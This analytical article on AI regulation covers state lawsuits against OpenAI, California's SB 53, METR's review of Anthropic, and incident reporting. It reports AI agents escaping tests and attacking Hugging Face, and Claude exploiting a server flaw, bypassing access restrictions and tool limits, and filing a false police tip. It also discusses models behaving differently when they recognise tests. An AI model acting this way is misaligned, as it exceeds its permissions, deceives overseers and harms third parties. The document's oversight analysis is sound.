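The puffery defense fits Altman's "team of Ph.D. level experts" better than it fits "safe". Few people would take the Ph.D. phrase literally, although OpenAI weakened the defense by also advertising that its agent "notably surpasses human performance" on data science tasks. The defense is weaker for a safety promise to parents because the FTC presumes that safety claims influence buyers.

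OpenAI can blame misuse, arguing that a gunman is responsible for a shooting and that a teenager who lacked a parent's permission was breaking the rules. Supplements are legally judged by their recommended use, but ChatGPT has no recommended dose and OpenAI promotes it for almost everything, so it is hard to say which conversations count as misuse. A promise to keep teenagers safe should also cover the many who test limits.

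It is hard to establish that a chatbot caused a user's death because, as with strokes among supplement users, some of the deaths would have happened anyway. At the national suicide rate of roughly 14 per 100,000 people a year, about 14,000 of every 100 million chatbot users would die by suicide each year, and some of them would have discussed suicide with the chatbot first. Investigators have far more detail from the transcripts than the FDA had about most ephedra users, but they can't tell from them what a person would have done without the chatbot.

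This defense matters most for the negligence and product liability claims, which depend on what ChatGPT caused. The product liability claims could also fail if a court decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. To prove deception, Florida has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. It does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any death, much as the FTC did not have to prove that Prevagen made anyone ill.

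Florida's claim of an unfair practice is more ambitious. The state alleges that ChatGPT causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs its benefits. The FDA also weighed harms against benefits for ephedra, but it had trials showing only modest weight loss. Florida describes the harms at length but does little to measure the benefits. OpenAI will say these include helping a very large number of people with schoolwork, jobs and health questions.

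OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the eight suits may predate the teen version. The newer safeguards could persuade a judge that a court order is unnecessary, though they don't make earlier advertisements true. The states reply that the teen version may be no safer, and in October the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported that some of the teen version's protections didn't work as intended. Courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove earlier negligence, so the lawsuits give OpenAI little reason to delay improvements.

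### What the states want a court to order

According to Kampmark, the remedies the states seek go beyond new advertising and include civil penalties, refunds, surrender of profits, age checks, deletion of data, verified testing of models, and prompt disclosure when an AI agent escapes from a test. Arkansas also wants to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until independent monitors confirm that its safeguards protect the public.

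Florida made a similar request in September. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state asked the court to bar OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors.

These requests go well beyond the Prevagen order, which banned eight statements and left the pill on sale. They also fit poorly with a claim of deception, since a company can stop deceiving people by dropping or correcting the statement. They fit better with a public nuisance claim, where an order is meant to end a danger. But a judge who granted them would have to decide which outsiders were qualified and what tests a model had to pass. Congress has set no such standard, and an order from a court in Highlands County, Florida, would affect models that OpenAI develops in California and sells worldwide.

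The states can also seek money that the FTC often can't, because *AMG* limits only the FTC's powers. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) puts Florida's maximum penalty at $10,000 per violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. Five deceptive advertisements would cost OpenAI at most $50,000, but if the court counted each child who used ChatGPT as a violation, 10,000 children would bring the maximum to $100 million. A judge may still award nothing, as happened in New York's case against the makers of Prevagen, where the state also had the power to seek penalties.

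A settlement may be more likely than a large judgment. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, which ended a trial and settled claims by nearly every state. A similar deal with OpenAI could quickly improve protections for teenagers, but it would leave open what evidence a company needs before it calls a chatbot safe.

### Texas and California join in

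Texas sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection laws over a chatbot that the state says often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California's suit instead concerns AI models that acted without proper safeguards, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*.

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them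 closely. California calls these assurances misleading and alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

This is a claim about a process, so OpenAI's records can settle much of the dispute. They should show what the monitoring covered, which alerts it produced, who read them, and what the company did next. One escape doesn't prove that the assurances were false, because even a well-monitored test can fail. Logs showing that agents had been outside the test environment for weeks without anyone checking would be much more damaging.

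OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as losing control and how many tests it ran. An agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website is less serious than one that attacks another company, and 80 events in a thousand tests would be far more worrying than 80 in a hundred million. OpenAI said in October that its review had found nothing close to the July incident, which does not necessarily contradict that count.

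California complains that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. The FDA had a similar problem with Metabolife. OpenAI has at least disclosed a total of 80 events, but outsiders can't judge how serious they were without the details.

### What the FTC has asked for

On October 14, the day the eight states sued, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and to Anthropic, which had reported safety incidents of its own. The agency uses these demands, a kind of subpoena, to gather evidence before deciding whether to bring a case. International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Axios, reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long. The FTC wants records on security failures, privacy practices and safeguards, along with marketing material and internal documents about how the companies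 describe their products' abilities and risks to consumers. It also plans to make senior executives testify.

The request for both marketing material and internal records matters because substantiation depends on what a seller knew when it made a claim. With both, FTC staff can compare an advertisement with the test results the company had when the advertisement ran. Outsiders can compare it only with what the company chose to publish.

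The demands do not establish that either company broke the law or commit the FTC to suing anyone, and the public does not know which advertisements, if any, the agency considers misleading. If the FTC finds deception, *AMG* would make refunds hard to obtain, and the agency might settle for an order like Workado's that requires evidence for future claims.

The investigation is also in tension with the FTC's July proposal on steering a model's answers, because in its October demands the FTC asks whether the companies did enough to prevent harm. Developers need to know which kinds of steering the FTC considers protection and which it considers distortion.

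### From launch to lawsuit

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The table gives the approximate time from then to each step by public officials.

| Step | Date | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children | August 2025 | 2 years, 9 months |
| Florida announces a subpoena to OpenAI | April 2026 | 3 years, 4 months |
| Florida sues | June 2026 | 3 years, 6 months |
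| 15 states demand answers about the Hugging Face attack | August 2026 | 3 years, 8 months |
| Eight states sue, and the FTC issues its demands | October 2026 | 3 years, 10 months |
| California sues | November 2026 | almost 4 years |

The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) describes the first warning, which went to a dozen companies and mainly concerned sexual conversations with children. In an interview a month later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had talked with Altman about children's safety and felt "encouraged", according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The Hugging Face attack, ten months after that interview, gave the states a second reason to act. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI and accused it of a complete lack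 of oversight, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

Florida moved much faster than the regulators in the Prevagen case, who sued about ten years after sales began. The FTC's four cases over AI products took between two and six years from the earliest known claims to a final order, but those companies settled. Some of OpenAI's claims are much newer than ChatGPT. The company introduced parental controls in September 2025, for example, and Florida challenged its promotion of them within nine months.

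However, filing a lawsuit doesn't by itself stop a company from making the disputed claims. If Florida's case takes as long as the Prevagen case took from filing to the removal of the advertising, OpenAI could keep using the disputed statements until May 2034. The Prevagen jury could evaluate a pill that was still on sale. But OpenAI had already gone from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5 by the time Florida sued, so a jury will probably have to judge safety claims about models that the company has since replaced.

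## California's rule on misleading statements, and outside checks of AI developers

The states' suits against OpenAI rely mainly on general consumer protection and public nuisance laws. California also has a law, SB 53, specifically for companies that train the most capable AI models. Since January 2026, it has required the largest of them to publish rules for managing catastrophic risks and follow them. It also prohibits them from misleading the public about the risks or their own compliance.

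### What SB 53 makes enforceable

The legislature passed SB 53 a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before the final vote, calls the new bill "very light-touch". SB 53's full duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model.

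These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what protections they then apply, how they use outside evaluators, and how they manage models that only their own staff use. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. The law doesn't specify which tests a company must run or how much risk is too much.

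The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A chatbot that harmed thousands of teenagers one at a time would not meet this definition. The statement rule therefore doesn't cover claims about bias or most of the claims in Florida's lawsuit.

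Within those limits, a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The committee's summary doesn't limit the rule to advertising, so it could cover a blog post or an interview.

SB 53's rule covers only false or misleading statements, and legislators added an exception for those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This makes the rule weaker than the FTC's substantiation doctrine, which a sincere seller can still violate. Requiring reasonableness may restore part of the FTC's requirement, because a developer that called a risk low without testing for it would struggle to defend the statement. But the exception doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

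The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. Even the smallest company with the full duties takes in more than that in revenue each day. The law's record-keeping rules may matter more than its fines. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions where it can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations. An investigator would have a good chance of finding out what the company knew when it made a statement.

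### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In the law's second month, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

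OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it called the wording "ambiguous". In its view, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has both high cybersecurity risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had included this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. It added that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests, and that the company's internal experts agreed.

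Critics disputed both parts of this defense. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also noted that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The benchmark results are weak evidence, because a model can beat its rivals and still fall short of the level OpenAI had in mind. But OpenAI's evidence was also limited, since the company has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on tests it believes are reasonable substitutes.

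The good-faith exception would help OpenAI defend its public statement that it was "confident in our compliance". But the exception applies only to statements, and SB 53 separately requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If a court decided that OpenAI's framework did require the safeguards, an honest misreading might not excuse OpenAI for leaving them out. The law also requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification. If OpenAI's interpretation was a material change, a passage in one model's safety report might not meet that requirement.

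The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, not this dispute, and relied on other laws.

### Does the rule reward vague promises?

Suppose one developer promises to put a named set of safeguards in place before it releases any model with a "high" cybersecurity rating, and another promises to apply whatever safeguards it considers appropriate. An outsider who knows the rating and the safeguards can tell whether the first developer kept its promise. It is much harder to show that the second broke its promise, because that developer decides what is appropriate. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because OpenAI had written something fairly specific.

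SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the law requires a company to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The law also adds to developers' existing commercial reasons to talk less about catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts, where a careless sentence could be misleading.

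Some parts of the law work against this. A developer can't stay completely silent, because its framework must cover a list of topics, including its risk thresholds. If it later weakens a specific promise, it must publish the change and explain why. The good-faith exception also makes it safer to give an honest estimate that may prove wrong.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in applying the law. One option is to borrow Ferguson's reasoning in the IntelliVision case, that a company that leaves a word undefined is responsible for every reasonable meaning. If courts held developers to the strictest reasonable reading of an unclear framework, ambiguity would become a risk for the company that wrote it. This would not help with promises that are clear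 but undemanding, for which the state would have to set minimum standards.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A precise promise has limited use if only the company knows whether it kept it. Anthropic has let outsiders see more than the law requires. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team received company equipment and workspace.

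From August 12 to October 29, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as calling the access "unprecedented". However, Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

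METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at that rate and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on November 10 that it had met it, based on what it expected from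 future models.

### What the public version left out

Anthropic had discussed the same question in an August risk report. In the public version, it reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in that version was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators pointed to a factor of 1.97.

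In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models at the time was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also suggested that calling the speed-up roughly twofold would have been more informative than calling it less than twofold.

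Anthropic could defend the public sentence as a good-faith statement because it matched the company's central estimate. The omitted doubt still mattered, because a reader would have wanted to know how close the company was to its own threshold. News coverage, such as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), repeated the simpler version, that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. Nobody could have discovered the omission by reading only what Anthropic had published.

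METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accepted the conclusion in Anthropic's February risk report that the risk was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR (2026) considered weak evidence because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. The FTC likewise distinguishes between a true claim and one that the seller can support.

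### Redactions and independence

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether it mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

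Readers can still examine the benchmark evidence, which is much less conclusive. METR's main analysis found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. From these numbers alone, a reader could believe that the pace of progress had barely increased or that it had almost tripled, and would have to trust METR to be more confident than that.

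This arrangement is still much better than Evolv's with the center that tested its weapons scanners, which allegedly let the company help remove negative findings. METR kept control of its conclusions and told readers that evidence was missing.

Anthropic's terms have also improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate review in October, relied only on the company's internal report. It was done under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though the company made no redactions.

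But METR could see only what Anthropic agreed to show it. Midway through the larger review, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. A company that claims to put safety first should want someone to check that split. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

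METR took no payment from Anthropic, whereas supplement makers pay the certifiers whose seals they print. It did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data. Jobs are another possible conflict of interest, because few people have the skills to evaluate these companies and the companies want to hire them. One METR team member had discussed a role at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. One of the Carnegie report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

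A public authority could check a developer's safety claims without being invited. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. Members could then read the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

### Who has to hire an auditor

An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to win over opponents. Developers must still disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, though they can lawfully report that none were. Several newer rules and proposals go further.

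| Measure | Status | What it does about outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | signed in 2026 | sets up a framework for organizations that verify AI systems |
| California's AB 1405 | signed in 2026 | creates a registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence |
| Illinois's SB 315 | signed in July 2026 | requires annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| White House accord | voluntary | six companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 |
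| California's November recommendations | not yet law | would require outside testing during training, development and release |

Illinois was the first state to require annual audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Newsom's office calls the California laws the nation's first standards for such audits.

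The White House deadline for choosing auditors comes first. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to it. The companies will have to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

Without a public standard, an auditor may end up checking a company against rules the company wrote, and the company could pass by making those rules easy. California's advisers addressed this problem in the November recommendations. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a plan for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies. The state could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and limit the use of AI systems that design their own successors.

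The recommendations would make outside checks mandatory, but annual audits of every large developer would need many more qualified people. METR spent eleven weeks on one question at one company. Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors support SB 53's approach of trusting companies' expertise while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. They also think California needs to strengthen the organizations that evaluate AI.

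### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an auditor gets full access and tests a model 10,000 times without seeing a single dangerous answer. That doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

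(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. The table shows what such limits would mean for a chatbot that has a million conversations.

| Tests with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
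| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

A developer that has run 10,000 tests without a failure can't honestly claim fewer than 300 failures per million conversations on that evidence alone, though the true number could be much lower, even zero. To claim fewer than one per million, it would need three million tests without a failure.

The formula also assumes that the grader notices every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the limit doubles, so 10,000 tests with no detected failures are consistent with up to 600 failures per million conversations.

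The tests must also represent real use. Short questions in English would reveal little about long conversations in Spanish. Deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior are better at finding rare failures, but they don't show how often ordinary users would encounter failures, because ordinary users don't behave that way. An auditor needs both kinds of test and should report the results separately. If the developer then changes the model, the old results may no longer apply.

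### When a model behaves differently in tests

All of this fails if a model can recognize a test and behaves better during it. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 real conversations but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes none of them, 10,000 tests should produce about ten failures. If it recognizes 90% of them, the expected number falls to one, and the chance of seeing none is 37%. If it recognizes 99%, the chance of seeing none rises to 90%.

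The auditor would then report an upper limit of 300 failures per million conversations, when the true number is 1,000. If the model detected every test, running a billion more tests would not correct this error.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that test records can't establish that a model has no harmful aim, because a model that hides such an aim during tests leaves the same record as a model without one. They cite research in which models from several developers could tell tests apart from real use, so the concern is more than theoretical.

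They accept that tests work well for other claims. A tester can measure bias on a defined task, or show that a model has an ability by getting the model to use it. It is harder to test claims that something is absent, such as that a model has no hidden objectives or would not deceive its developer. Calling a model "aligned" involves claims of this kind.

They propose adding evidence from inside the model. One technique uses a probe, a simple program trained to recognize patterns in a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, false alarms would outnumber correct detections by about a hundred to one.

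They would combine probes with two other methods: disabling parts of the model to learn what those parts do, and comparing the model before and after its safety training. An outside verifier would repeat the developer's analysis inside a secure computing environment and publish the outcome, good or bad. They acknowledge that current environments can't handle the largest models at a practical cost, and that a developer might train a model to score well on the probes.

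Seth and Sankarapu find that, of the seven sets of rules they examine most closely, SB 53 has the largest gap between the evidence needed and the access available. They say it kept the stricter bill's claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the means of checking them. This is a little unfair to California. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it assesses risk and not to mislead people about it. It doesn't require proof that a model has no hidden objectives. A developer can comply by admitting that its tests can't rule them out, but a problem arises if it claims that the model has none despite lacking that evidence.

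### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use safety cases to make the limits of their evidence visible. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to AI. A developer starts with a claim that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot perform X harmful capability", then presents its evidence and argues that the evidence supports the claim.

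The main benefit of a safety case is that critics can see which step of the argument to challenge. OpenAI could have written its defense of GPT-5.3-Codex as a short safety case, claiming that the model lacks long-range autonomy and citing the test results and the experts' judgments as evidence. It would then have had to explain why a model that does poorly on these tests could not work independently for long periods outside them. OpenAI has acknowledged that this step is uncertain, and in a safety case it would have had to defend it before the release.

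Lee and colleagues also propose that a government body or an accredited third party check that each safety case is complete and its evidence authentic. A public registry would keep the approved versions. METR did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. It accepted the conclusion but rejected the staff survey as evidence for it.

A safety case is harder to write for an AI model than for an aircraft. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification and can list most of the ways it might fail, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. If a company builds a product on another developer's model, that model may also change without notice after the company has finished its safety case.

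Seth and Sankarapu support safety cases for claims that tests can measure. For hidden objectives, they object that a safety case based on behavioral tests misses whatever the tests miss. They are right that a better argument doesn't create better evidence. But a safety case for an "aligned" model would have to state the assumption that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Readers could then ask what evidence the developer has for that assumption, a question that the word "aligned" in an advertisement doesn't prompt.

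## Reporting harm and near misses from AI

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its AI model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing or internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts these actions into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its browsing tool.

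Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organizations involved, partly because they had asked it not to, so outsiders can check few of the details. The best-documented case is a false murder tip, because the police published their own account.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

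| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Claude submits the tip | July 18 | 0 |
| Anthropic discovers it | September 28 | 72 |
| Anthropic tells the police | October 7 | 81 |
| Anthropic publishes its report | October 9 | 83 |

The police had not noticed anything until they searched their records and found that the tip had gone to spam and never reached a homicide investigator. They did not explain why, but they called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

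Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. The company said it was changing its training to make this less likely. The tip doesn't fit that description well, since nothing in Claude's instructions prohibited submitting a form.

The tip was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but didn't. If the spam filter had let it through, a detective might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist. Near misses are useful to safety investigators because they usually outnumber accidents and often have the same causes. NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation near misses since 1976, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. AI developers have no similar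 protection when they report a near miss to the public.

### Which rules would have covered it

California's SB 53, whose ban on misleading statements applies only to catastrophic risk, is similarly narrow about incidents. A frontier developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
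- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior don't count.

The Philadelphia tip fits none of these, because nobody was hurt and Claude misled the police rather than Anthropic. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 also did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If a developer loses control of hundreds of agents and they break into another company, SB 53 does not require the developer to report it if nobody is injured.

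New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has a shorter deadline but largely copies California's definition. The EU's AI Act has a broader definition, which counts an event as a serious incident if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act sets separate duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and for sellers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

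| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | state Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act | large frontier developers | 72 hours | an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
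| EU, general-purpose models | developers of models with "systemic risk" | "without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| EU, high-risk systems | the system's provider | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most disruptive incidents | national authority where the incident happened | each country decides |

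Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, "without undue delay" means within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems take effect later, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main ones until as late as December 2027 or August 2028.

None of these laws gives the public a right to read the reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the New York and California laws with a similar one in Illinois. A developer could soon have to report a single incident to several governments, and the people affected might still not hear about it.

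The deadlines would also have done little to speed up the response in Philadelphia, because they start when the developer learns of an incident. The first 72 days of the 81-day delay passed before Anthropic discovered the tip, and a company that searches less would take longer to find out. Anthropic told the police nine days after the discovery, which would have met a 15-day deadline. A 72-hour deadline would have reduced the delay to 75 days.

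The federal government has also demanded reports, but without a law behind the demand. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that one of Anthropic's test models submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and learned of them from Anthropic on October 8. The next day, the leaders of the White House task force on AI declared that notification is "not optional" for any AI company, but they did not specify a penalty for failing to report.

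*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a task force that gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is to build a system that warns the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

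### Harms that are too ordinary to report

Most of the harm alleged in the lawsuits against OpenAI would not count as a critical safety incident under California or New York law. The death of Sam Nelson, which his parents blame on ChatGPT's drug advice, is one example. A single death is far below California's threshold for a catastrophe, and a chatbot that answers a question badly is not out of its developer's control in any usual sense.

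Doctors also have no obvious place to report a case of harm involving AI. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who spent three weeks in the hospital with bromide poisoning. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. His doctors published the case in a medical journal, but they never saw the conversation, so they could not establish what ChatGPT had told him.

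A supplement company that learned of a hospital stay like this one would have had to tell the FDA, but OpenAI had no such duty. The EU's definition could cover such a case because it has no minimum number of victims. But the developer would first have to learn about the case and conclude that its model had probably contributed.

California is a partial exception for "companion" chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs. Starting in July 2027, SB 243 requires their operators to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This count is hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in danger, if the operator gets better at recognizing them, or if the operator starts showing a helpline number to everyone. It also leaves out the users whom the chatbot failed to refer, who matter most to a regulator.

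### What crash reports have taught regulators

Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles that drive themselves or help with steering and speed. A crash can qualify if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. The company doesn't have to decide whether the system was to blame, so it has less room for a self-serving judgment than a developer has under California's test of whether it lost "control".

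In roughly the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392, or 70%. NHTSA warned readers not to rank companies by these totals. Tesla's cars automatically send the company data about many crashes, while some other manufacturers had to wait for a customer or the police to tell them. Tesla also had many cars with driver assistance on the road, and the agency lacked the mileage data to calculate crash rates.

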